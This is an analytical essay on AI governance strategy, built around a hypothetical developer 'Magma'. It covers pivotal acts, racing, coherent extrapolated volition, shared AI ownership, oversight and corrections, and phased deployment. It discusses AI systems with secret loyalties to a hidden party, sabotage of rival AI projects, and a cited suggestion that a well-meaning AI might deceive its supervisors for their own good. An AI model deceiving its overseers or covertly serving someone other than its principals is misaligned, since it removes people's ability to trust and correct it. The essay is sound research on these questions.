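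Magma could try to keep its intentions secret, but that would be difficult over several years, since staff move between AI companies and talk to one another. Secrecy would also be hard to reconcile with a deployment pact, which depends on rivals trusting Magma's good faith enough to give up their systems.

### A process instead of an act

Critch agrees that the world needs to change course, but wants many institutions to bring that about. His simplified example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is made far more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, and what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

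He thinks a process would be safer because it changes the world one piece at a time, and easier because it doesn't constantly alarm people or require a staff of would-be saboteurs. It might also need less powerful AI. A company acting alone has to find every hidden chip against the owner's wishes, but inspectors with a legal right to enter data centres could do much of that work with ordinary tools. They would then rely less on an AI that nobody is sure they can control.

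In a comment under Critch's post, Yudkowsky objected that the immune system sounds mild only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and he asked what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Others asked what would happen after a false alarm, or if the suspicious computers were in China or Russia and the system's operators were in the United States. The complexity needed to recognise rogue AI might also make the system possible for a rogue AI to hack.

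These are fair questions that the example leaves open. However, a monitoring system with many owners can have courts, appeals and rules about who may use force, even if none of these exist yet. A company that acts in secret can't set them up beforehand, and it would face the same false alarms and reluctant governments.

A more serious problem is that governments may not agree in time. Supporters of a pivotal process hope that developers will show officials what their systems can do, and that officials will then support strict rules. Sceptics answered in 2022 that governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though people know what a plague looks like and there is much less money in making viruses than in making AI. They thought it optimistic to expect a worldwide agreement on AI within a few years when governments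 hadn't agreed on the easier case. Some sceptics accepted that planning a pivotal act does harm, but thought one developer was so much more likely to succeed than a group of governments that the harm didn't matter.

That comparison leaves out how much each has to accomplish. Governments would have to agree with each other, which they often fail to do. The lone developer would have to align an enormously powerful system on the first attempt and then resist every government on Earth, which nobody has ever done. It isn't obvious which is less likely. Partial agreements also have some value, since a treaty covering most of the world's advanced chips could still slow AI development, while a partly completed pivotal act might start a war.

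### If alignment is solved but anyone can have the AI

A successful process might still leave too many people with dangerous AI. Suppose alignment turns out to be easy and AI reliably does what its owner wants. If nobody restricts AI, more and more companies and governments will own systems that can improve themselves and design new weapons. Any owner could tell its AI to hide, grow stronger and attack. Even if the other owners all prefer peace, they may fear that somebody else will strike first.

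Suppose each owner has an independent 1% chance every year of launching an attack that nobody can stop. The chance of at least one such attack within ten years is:

| Number of owners | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 3 | 26% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 30 | 95% |

This is a better argument for limiting the number of owners than for having only one. A few governments or companies could agree to prevent others from building such systems and to watch each other. That would be a joint pivotal act, and it might involve less secrecy and less risk of a war between them.

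The danger also depends on how easily an attacker can win. If a single surprise attack could defeat everybody, the first developer could probably carry out a pivotal act before the others caught up. Defences good enough to stop a pivotal act would also hinder an ordinary attacker. The worst situation is in between, where a pivotal act might work but would kill many people. The first developer then hesitates, more actors acquire the technology, and an attack that kills most people may be easier than one that controls them. Nuclear weapons are a mildly encouraging precedent, since no state has used one in war since 1945, but only nine states have them, and a warhead is much harder to copy than a file.

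### The unilateralist's curse

Having several developers can be dangerous even if none of them is malicious. Suppose five developers could each carry out a drastic act, such as a cyberattack on every other AI project, that would in fact do great harm. Each developer studies the matter carefully and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the act would do good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is 41%.

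When any member of a group can act for everyone, the member who most overestimates the value of acting decides for the rest. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The chance that someone acts mistakenly grows with the size of the group, and it rises to 47% with the leader and the five followers that Yudkowsky expects within two years.

The same arithmetic applies to the mild plan. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly declaring their own dangerous system safe, there is again a 41% chance that at least one of them deploys a dangerous system.

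If at least three of the five had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 41% to under 1%. If the act were good instead, and each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, a majority would still approve it 99% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would block it 41% of the time, which is a reason not to give every developer a veto.

Real developers are less independent than this. They read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they may all make the same mistake. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of the harmful act would be 10% no matter how many developers there were, and a vote wouldn't help. A vote also wouldn't stop a developer who rejected the result.

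Even without a vote, Magma can learn from what the other developers think. Suppose it starts out thinking the act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of the five developers judges such questions correctly 90% of the time. If Magma favours the act and the other four oppose it, the chance that it is good is only about 1 in 730. But Magma shouldn't count silence as opposition, because the others may not be able to act or may never have considered it. It also can't easily ask them, because a company that plans to sabotage its rivals has to hide the plan from them, even though they might point out its mistake.

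### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad idea even from a selfish point of view, although Premises 1 and 2 make it look like self-defence. They write mainly about states, and say a state is racing when its main aim in AI policy is to develop very capable AI first. For much of the argument, they accept the claims of racing's supporters that such AI is coming soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that a rival's victory would be terrible.

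The first objection is that aligning AI would remove only one of at least five ways it could cause a catastrophe. People could misuse an obedient AI to seize power. Rivals might start a war to prevent its completion. A rapid series of disruptions could cause society to break down, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over control to AI. If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23%, and solving alignment completely would reduce it only to about 19%.

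Society also has to respond to these other risks, and AI can't speed that up very much, because legislators have to debate, rival states have to negotiate, and institutions have to adapt. A race shortens the time for all of this and gives developers a reason to keep their work secret. It also makes some safety research less useful, since discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if the race keeps its developer from stopping.

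If AI could locate enough of a country's nuclear-armed submarines and missiles, a rival might hope to destroy them in a surprise attack. A government that feared this would have to react quickly to ambiguous warnings, which would make an accidental war more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of their argument by changing one state's payoffs a step at a time:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
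|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, a state should hold back if it is more than one-third confident that the other will too. That is the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman described, though with a higher threshold than their 11%. The exact threshold isn't important, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care only about the order of the payoffs.

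They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. Even in the last row of the table, such a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their main answer is that nobody can be certain, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. In 2025 they didn't think a true race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved freely between companies and countries, and anyone could download many leading models. That reassurance doesn't apply to Magma if its rivals are already competing hard.

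States could also threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. This might gain time for negotiations. But if data centres became very hard to hack, states could carry out the threat only with missiles, and better algorithms might eventually let people build such systems without large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether the threat would do more good than harm, and a company could hardly use this strategy.

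### How much depends on alignment and time?

A 2024 comparison of plans for governing transformative AI suggests that the right choice depends on how hard alignment is and how much time is left. It covers three strategies:

- Cooperative development: national and international rules reduce racing and help trustworthy developers stay ahead, so that they can build AI that protects everyone.
- Strategic advantage: the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, formally or in practice, and hurries to build aligned AI first.
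- Global moratorium: countries jointly stop development above a certain level of capability until it is safer to continue.

Its conclusions are roughly these:

| Time until transformative AI | Easier alignment | Moderately hard alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three years | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Under five years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
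| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight, or possibly strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If transformative AI is decades away, countries have time to develop rules and researchers have time to learn how to align AI, so there is little reason to risk a confrontation. If time is short and alignment is easy, the main danger is misuse, which a powerful coalition might prevent. But if alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins, because nobody could control the result.

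Magma expects to build transformative AI within a year, which puts it in the top row. Cooperative development doesn't appear there, which seems to count against cooperative goals, but none of the strategies has a company acting alone. Under strategic advantage, a government takes charge of Magma. A moratorium needs more international agreement than cooperative development does, so a company that wanted one would have to persuade almost everybody. The cooperative strategy relies on careful developers having a lead, much as the mild plan does.

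The table also assumes that all three strategies are possible and equally attractive apart from the effects of alignment and time. But in the comparison, a moratorium is the least likely to happen, and strategic advantage is the most dangerous in itself because so much depends on the character of whoever ends up in control. Magma's leaders would have to weigh a moratorium, which might work if countries agreed to it, against seeking strategic advantage, which they could start at once but might bitterly regret.

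They should also consider how easily they could change their minds. Cooperative rules can become stricter until they amount to a moratorium, or a government can abandon them and race. A moratorium can end in cooperative development, though chips may have improved so much in the meantime that AI would then advance suddenly. Switching from seeking strategic advantage to cooperating is much harder, because by then the other side has started its own project and has good reason to distrust any offer to stop.

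## What would cooperative goals require of the AI itself?

A developer with a cooperative goal could still build an AI that nobody else would accept. If the AI does whatever Magma's leaders tell it, everyone else has to trust those leaders and their successors never to ask for anything terrible. Magma therefore has to choose an alignment target, which means deciding what its AI should pursue or obey and whose wishes count.

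| Alignment target | Why outsiders might accept it | Why they might not | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience to the developer | The developer can quickly correct an AI that goes wrong | The developer can also use it to seize power | Easiest to define |
| Obedience to users within public rules | Many people get an AI that works for them, and anyone can read its limits | The developer writes the rules and can change them | Harder, because users' wishes conflict and no rule covers every case |
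| An aggregate of many people's values | Everyone's wishes count | Nobody can easily check that the AI has combined them properly | Hardest |

AI companies currently sell AI that mostly obeys its users within public rules. This fits Karnofsky's modest end state fairly well, because people go on pursuing their own aims under their existing governments. But the rules have to cover more as the AI becomes more powerful. If two companies each ask an AI to hack the other, it can refuse both. If the same AI runs much of the economy and both companies want the same land, refusing isn't enough, and somebody has to decide how the AI should weigh their interests.

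### A target that rivals could share

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) is the best-known proposal for combining everybody's wishes. An extremely powerful AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that most of them would share. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is inside, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is to have box B.

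Yudkowsky's method differs from a majority vote in that a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky meant the method only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace entirely.

One of his aims was to avoid giving anyone a reason to fight over who programs the AI. He imagines asking people what advice they would give to a programmer they don't trust, after deleting their own names from the answer. In his example, unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of ruining the future of Islam wonder what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building the same thing. The American would never agree to implement the Qur'an, so they need advice that could correct his deepest errors even though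 he doesn't know what they are. They might tell him to work out what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the calculation. If that is good advice for him, they should follow it themselves.

The race model shows how much a shared target could help. Suppose Magma is ahead of its rival by 0.2 and both promise to install the same target. The rival values a safe victory by Magma at 1 if Magma keeps its promise and at 0 if it doesn't. If q is the rival's confidence that Magma will keep it, the victory is worth q on average. The rival's enmity is then 1 − q, and Magma's safety can be as high as 0.2/(1 − q):

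| Rival's confidence in Magma | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% or more | 0% |

If the rival only half believes the promise, a 60% risk remains. Outsiders therefore have to be able to check the target, but coherent extrapolated volition is about as hard to check as any target could be.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether even careful and unselfish projects would still have something to fight over. He thought they would probably agree that they didn't know, and could agree not to care until they did. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, makes a similar point with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure or a compromise between the two. But both might accept an AI that works out the answer from evidence, especially if they agree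 to this before it has produced one.

### Objections to combining everyone's values

People's wishes might still conflict after this extrapolation. Arbital proposes that the AI should then leave the disputed matters alone. If nearly everybody wants to stay alive but people can't agree on pizza toppings, it should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings. This approach works less well for disputes in which doing nothing favours one side, such as whether to stop a parent from raising a child in a way most people think is cruel.

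Somebody also has to decide whether to look at the result before the AI acts on it. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system and looked at the result, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and overruled it. But a programming mistake could have destroyed them if they hadn't looked. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one tolerant person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. That person would hold a veto over humanity's future, and rival developers would have good reason to fight over who it was.

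Most people might choose something monstrous, however well informed they were. Arbital imagines that 90% of humanity would be happy to create artificial people and enslave them. It suggests letting the people who contributed to the project vote on the result, with votes weighted by contribution. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's wishes that would ignore other people if it had the power to. If the contributors reject that as well, the AI shuts down. This may prevent a catastrophe, but it gives Magma and its backers a veto that nobody else has, which would be hard for a rival to accept.

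The method of combining wishes can also reward threats. Suppose that if people can't agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. If 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. The other 99% should then be willing to give up everything to avoid being tortured. Thomas Cederborg raised this objection, and Yudkowsky accepted it in a note he added to the article in 2023. Yudkowsky also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem wasn't smart enough to implement the proposal, and that this might include him.

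A reader commenting on the article points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which gives the most powerful people a reason to refuse. A developer with 1,000 employees would have to give up a 20% chance of winning the race for about one eight-millionth of the influence over the future. Staff with modest wants may gladly accept that, but others may refuse. Weights based on people's present influence would suit developers better, but a farmer in a poor country would have little reason to call the result fair.

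Finally, coherent extrapolated volition comes too late to settle the race between developers. Arbital calls it far too difficult a target for anyone's first very powerful AI. It recommends first building a simpler AI to carry out a limited pivotal act, then adopting the shared target for the second AI. Other developers would then have to accept being stopped by force in return for a promise about what happens afterwards.

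### Sharing an AI when the owners disagree about the facts

A smaller group might find it easier to share an AI. Two developers or two governments could own one together and agree how much weight it gives each of them. A natural way is to multiply each owner's satisfaction by a fixed weight, add the results, and have the AI choose whatever produces the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi proved that this is the right form if the owners have the same beliefs and want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that can't be made better for one owner without making it worse for another.

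Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights no longer work if the owners have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this to sharing because each expects to win the bet.

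No robot with fixed weights can do this. With equal weights, giving each person half the cake scores 20 and giving one person all of it scores 15, so the robot always cuts it in half. If Alice has more than two-thirds of the weight, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal AI has to do two things. It must use each owner's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that owner. It must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the AI has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red:

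- Alice: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Bob: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Dividing both by their total, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and cutting it in half scores 20, so she gets all of it.

The weights can shift very quickly. If several independent observations all turn out as Alice predicted, with the same 90% and 10% each time, the result is:

| Observations | Alice's weight | Bob's weight |
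|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.0014 |

Bob was happy to sign the contract, but after the first observation he has good reason to regret it. Suppose Alice and Bob are two developers, their weights are also their shares of the benefits, and either could leave and restart their own project with a 25% chance of winning everything. Bob stays while his share is 50% and leaves once it falls to 10%. Critch and Russell mention this difficulty. They think making such bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties still honour the contract after someone has lost a bet.

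If they can't count on that, they can make smaller bets. Suppose the robot can also cut the cake into a three-quarter share, which Alice and Bob each value at 25, and a quarter share, which they each value at 10. If the winner of the bet gets three-quarters, each of them expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10, or 23.5. This is less than 27 but more than 20, and if Bob loses, he won't leave as long as he can get no more than 10 elsewhere.

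The theorem also creates a problem for a developer that wants to share an AI with the public. Magma's staff know much more about AI than most people do, so they would probably win most of the bets, and the public would lose influence because it was badly informed. Critch and Russell assume that the owners know one another's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account, which wouldn't be true here. Magma would have to share what it knew before anyone agreed on the weights. Coherent extrapolated volition partly avoids the problem, because people who knew the same facts would disagree about them less, so their weights would change less.

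### Why aligned AIs might fail to reach a deal

Developers that don't want to share one AI may each deploy their own. War is usually worse for both sides than some available compromise. But in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that these systems could fail to settle a dispute peacefully, even if each were aligned with its developer and much more intelligent than people. The American and Soviet governments both thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they came close to starting one over Cuba in 1962.

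One difficulty is that there may be several reasonable compromises. Suppose Magma's AI and a rival's AI are dividing some resources, and have these options (the numbers are invented):

| | Magma's AI gets | The rival's AI gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest total | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Magma trained its AI to look for the largest total and the rival trained its AI to insist on equality, each AI will regard the other's offer as unfair. Either AI could give in, but its developer may have trained it to refuse unfair offers, because an AI that accepts every offer is easy to exploit. Both sides may then end up with nothing.

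People show similar differences. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a second player a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second refuses. Torges cites a study in which average offers from Western university students were usually between 42% and 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone used to offers of 45% might well reject 25%. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less with people from other cultures than with their own group, but Torges considers it weak, because they might simply distrust strangers.

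The AIs may also start with different beliefs about each other. Suppose the rival's AI threatens to fight unless Magma's AI gives up something worth 20, and Magma's AI would lose 100 in a fight. Magma's AI should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. If its training has mostly involved opponents who bluff, it may put the chance at 10% and refuse. If the threat was real, the two sides go to war even though neither made a mistake in its reasoning.

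Leaving the AIs to sort this out themselves may not work, because any rule they choose for settling disputes will favour one of them. They would first have to bargain over the rule, and could disagree about that in the same way. Torges allows that sufficiently reasonable systems might reach an agreement through discussion, but he doesn't think training will reliably produce such systems.

This is why he wants developers to deal with the problem before deployment, while they still don't know who would gain. In the example, Magma's AI gets 3 more if both systems seek the largest total than if both insist on equal shares, and the rival's AI gets 2 less. If neither developer knows which position its AI will be in, the largest total is worth 5.5 to each and equal shares are worth 5. They can easily agree, because the choice between the two rules matters much less than avoiding conflict. Agreement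 may also be easier if human negotiators care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting the best possible terms.

Developers could make their systems compatible, for example by training them to use the same procedure for important negotiations or by testing them against each other before release. Or they could build one system together. Torges tentatively prefers a joint system because it leaves no separate AIs to bargain and is harder to abandon. But it would need a complicated shared organisation, and its owners would still face Alice and Bob's problem. He expects most developers to find compatible systems easier, and knows of no case in which organisations merged just to solve this kind of coordination problem.

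A deployment pact would avoid bargaining between its members' AIs if they deployed only one system, but it wouldn't prevent bargaining with systems outside the pact. If the members deploy several systems, they should standardise how the systems negotiate but not how they are aligned, so that they don't all fail together.

### Secret loyalties

All of these arrangements assume that the AI has the target its developer announced. It might instead have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its proper users or owners but works for somebody else, such as the company's chief executive or an engineer who tampered with its training. Governments and rivals could accept its public rules, give it important work, and find out much later that it had been helping one person to take power. Since AI increasingly helps to build its successors, such a system might also pass its loyalty on to them.

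*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. Its proposed remedies include audits to check AI systems for secret loyalties, openness about what the systems can do, monitoring of what they do, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. It adds that people who aren't worried about misaligned AI may still be worried about a coup, so this risk could be a more persuasive reason to slow down.

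Most of these remedies protect a company from its own staff more than they protect outsiders from the company, because a chief executive who planted a secret loyalty in the AI could also choose the auditors. A rival deciding how much to trust Magma would want auditors who could examine the training process and didn't depend on Magma for their jobs. In the race example above, the rival had to be 80% confident before Magma could take every precaution.

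### What developers tell their AI about power

Magma could also train its AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, including Magma. Soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to take part in coups, and an AI that does their work could provide some of the same protection by refusing too.

Anthropic included such a rule in the constitution for Claude that it published on 21 January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes the constitution as an 84-page document intended mainly for Claude itself to read. As quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Claude's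 constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, also lets anyone use the text without permission, so a rival could adopt the same rule.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The late 2025 version ranks the instructions OpenAI's models should follow, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, and tells the models not to pursue other goals, such as increasing OpenAI's revenue. In it, OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic life. This is the company's promise, so it protects outsiders only as far as they trust OpenAI to keep it. Anthropic's rule at least tells the AI what to do if the company breaks its promises.

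But Anthropic trains Claude and could train a private copy without the rule, so somebody who controls training could get help with a coup even if the ordinary version might refuse an employee who asked. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) objects that calling the document a constitution risks hiding who has power over the AI and who is accountable for its behaviour. A national constitution binds a government partly because the government can't rewrite it alone, but Anthropic can rewrite Claude's. However, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (thezvi) argues that it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change and the document is at best a second draft. Magma could keep most of its rules easy to amend but require outside approval for any change to the rule about helping Magma itself.

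The AI would also have to judge what counts as illegitimate, which people often disagree about. If a government orders Magma to help shut down a rival's data centre, one side may call it law enforcement and the other a seizure of power. An AI that refuses too readily could obstruct a legitimate government, while one that defers to anyone who claims authority would offer little protection against a coup.

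### Which properties matter most?

Lifland and Siegmann list six properties that would make an advanced AI useful to Magma without making it too dangerous. They were writing about Magma's goals in general, so the last two columns here are a judgement about what would change if those goals were cooperative:

| Property | Meaning | Importance under a cooperative goal | Likely cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
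| Differential capability | It is good at the particular tasks that serve Magma's goals | The tasks change: more defence, inspection and alignment research, and less that merely extends Magma's lead | Magma gives up some profitable or militarily useful skills |
| Value-alignment | It pursues what people would want it to pursue | Essential, but Magma has to say which people | Low if the training works |
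| Corrigibility | People can correct its objectives | Higher, if Magma shares control over corrections | Moderate, because it may have to wait for approval |
| Honesty | It says what it believes | Higher, because outsiders rely on its answers | Usually low |
| Legibility | People can easily follow its reasoning | Higher, because outsiders have to check it | Possibly high |
| Robustness | It keeps the other properties in unforeseen situations | Higher, because many parties depend on it | Mostly time spent on testing |

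Cooperative goals would change the requirement for honesty the most. Lifland and Siegmann treat honesty as a means to other ends, and suggest that an AI with thoroughly good values might sometimes deceive its supervisors for their own good. Magma might tolerate this in an AI it trusted completely, but a rival government could hardly accept it, because it would have no way to tell a well-meant lie from a hostile one.

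Corrigibility could make things better or worse for outsiders, depending on who does the correcting. If only Magma can change the AI's objectives, a corrigible AI is simply obedient to Magma. Suppose three organisations control it instead. Each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to redirect it for its own benefit, and a 20% chance of missing a real danger:

| Number that must agree | Chance of a selfish change | Chance of failing to stop the AI when it is dangerous |
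|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 49% |

The best arrangement here requires all three to agree before anyone can change the AI's objectives, but lets any one of them shut the AI down. There would need to be some penalty for misusing the shutdown power, or a rival could keep switching off Magma's AI to catch up. The arrangement also makes it easier to combine corrigibility with a rule against helping Magma seize power. The AI could refuse to help Magma do so, and still not resist if somebody then shut it down.

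Legibility may require giving up more capability than the other properties do. An AI that explains every step in terms people understand may have to avoid methods that work better but are harder to explain. Lifland and Siegmann say it might not be worth making an AI 100 times less capable to make it twice as legible, although they think real developers invest so little in safety that such trade-offs hardly matter yet. If capability doubles every four months, a hundredfold reduction would set Magma back about 27 months, which is more than its lead. Even halving the AI's capability would set Magma back four months.

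A developer that has to win can't do much of this. Magma could do more if it were willing to let a rival go first, or if its rivals had to meet the same standard and lost the same four months. Even then there is a limit, because Karnofsky's plan relies on safe systems, and the people working with them, being at least as powerful together as the unsafe systems that others might deploy. If Magma and its partners make their AI so legible and so restricted that it can't find the security holes a misaligned system would exploit, outsiders may trust it completely but get no protection from it.

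## What would cooperative goals change about release, sharing and stopping?

Even if Magma builds an AI that outsiders could trust, Magma still has to decide when to release it, what to tell other developers, and when to stop. *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) divides these decisions into three phases: before safe transformative AI exists, once Magma has it, and after the risk from misaligned AI has fallen.

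He also imagines an international AI agency, which could be anything from a private non-profit to a body created by treaty. The agency tracks projects that might build transformative AI and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. He assumes that Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other. He doesn't describe a unilateral Magma, but we can fairly easily work out where one would behave differently.

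### Before safe transformative AI exists

In the first phase, Magma either hasn't finished its system or can't be confident that it is aligned. Most of its effort should go into alignment. It also needs good internal security to stop thieves from taking the model's weights and the AI from exploiting security holes.

A unilateral Magma would also want to protect its models from theft. But if it found a flaw in widely used software, it might fix its own copy and tell nobody, because a weakness in a rival's systems could be useful later. A cooperative Magma would report the flaw, and might also help its rivals improve their security, since a stolen model is dangerous no matter who trained it.

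Karnofsky also wants Magma to produce public goods, such as evidence about whether misalignment is a real danger and which alignment methods work. A unilateral Magma would publish the results that attract customers and keep its failures to itself, although the failures may be more useful to others. Suppose five developers are considering a training method that seems to make AI honest but teaches it to hide its lies. If each would need three months to discover this, the first to find and report it saves the other four a combined year of work. The report might also alert a developer that would never have noticed the problem.

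Magma can't yet offer anyone a safe transformative AI for defence, but weaker models can find security holes. A cooperative Magma would offer these models to the people who maintain important software, including those who can't pay much, while a unilateral Magma would serve its best customers.

A cooperative Magma would ask governments for monitoring and safety standards that apply to itself, while a unilateral Magma would prefer subsidies, or restrictions that fall mainly on its rivals. Some requests could come from either, because a cooperative developer might also want to restrict a careless rival. A useful test is whether Magma would still support the rule it is requesting if it fell behind its rivals.

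### Once Magma has a safe system

In the second phase, Magma has a powerful and reliably aligned AI, but less careful developers may still deploy dangerous ones. Karnofsky wants Magma to spread its AI through businesses, non-profits and governments so that misaligned systems have fewer openings. Suppose a misaligned AI attacks 20 organisations, and Magma's AI stops 90% of attacks on those that use it. If all 20 use it, the attacker gets into two of them on average. If Magma charges so much that only half can afford it, the attacker gets into 11 on average.

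Wide release can also help attackers, who could use an AI that finds security holes. Magma could therefore give defenders access first. If the AI can find 1,000 serious holes in common software and the maintainers can fix 50 a day, the maintainers need access 20 days before everyone else. In practice they would need longer, since people are slow to install updates. A unilateral Magma might also restrict access, but it would choose who gets access based on what they could do for Magma.

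Magma should make its alignment methods cheaper and easier to use, and offer them to other developers. If Magma's goals were unilateral, it would treat these methods as a trade secret, because being the only company with a safe product is very profitable.

Karnofsky also wants Magma to keep improving its AI so that safe systems stay ahead of unsafe ones. A unilateral Magma would do the same, so an outsider couldn't tell the two apart by how fast they progressed. But Karnofsky's Magma would help the agency use Magma's best systems to find and counter dangerous projects, which would give the agency a say in how Magma used its lead.

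### Force and risky deployment

These measures may fail. If other developers seem about to deploy AI so dangerous that even the best safe systems couldn't contain the harm, Karnofsky thinks the agency should act or ask governments to act, with help from Magma and other companies. Governments could clamp down on AI development and threaten to use powerful technology against anyone who refused to comply.

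He leaves the decision with governments partly because they have restricted dangerous things before, such as chemical weapons and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. They also have courts and armies. A company that attacked its competitors would look as if it just wanted to eliminate them. Magma could argue for suppression, but he expects a respected agency to have more influence. Whoever approaches a government should already know its officials well, because a clumsy warning could persuade it to rush out the most powerful AI it can before its rivals do.

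*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments step in much earlier, with a treaty to halt dangerous advances until AI development can continue without the risk of catastrophe. Magma wouldn't have to judge when the emergency had begun, since the treaty would already apply.

If developers leave force to governments, governments could abuse it instead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to Anthropic's proposals for regulation on these grounds. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports his complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a fair objection to a regulator that nobody can overrule, but a poor argument for giving the same power to a company,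 which would have even less supervision.

Karnofsky allows for one more option. Magma might deploy an AI that has a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned because others are about to deploy something worse. He thinks this should be a true last resort, as Magma will be biased towards acting first, and fairly small errors are enough to make the wrong choice look right:

| | What Magma believes | The truth |
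|---|---|---|
| Chance that Magma's AI causes a catastrophe | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the rival deploys if Magma waits | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival's AI then causes a catastrophe | 40% | 40% |
| Risk if Magma deploys | 20% | 30% |
| Risk if Magma waits | 36% | 24% |

Magma should wait even if deploying its AI would stop the rival completely. It could still deploy later, whereas it might be unable to recall a misaligned AI.

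### After the risk of misalignment has fallen

In the third phase, many people have advanced AI that does what they ask, and the main danger is that some will misuse it, perhaps to seize power permanently. A cooperative Magma would now have to worry about its own leaders as well as thieves and rivals, because its leaders control much of the technology a coup would need.

During the emergency, Magma may have received secret information about its rivals, special access to governments, and permission to use its AI in ways that nobody would normally allow. A cooperative Magma would also ask governments to end these arrangements. A unilateral one would have a strong incentive to claim that the emergency was continuing, and outsiders might find this hard to disprove if Magma's own AI did most of the monitoring. The agency, or someone else outside Magma, should therefore decide when the third phase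 has begun.

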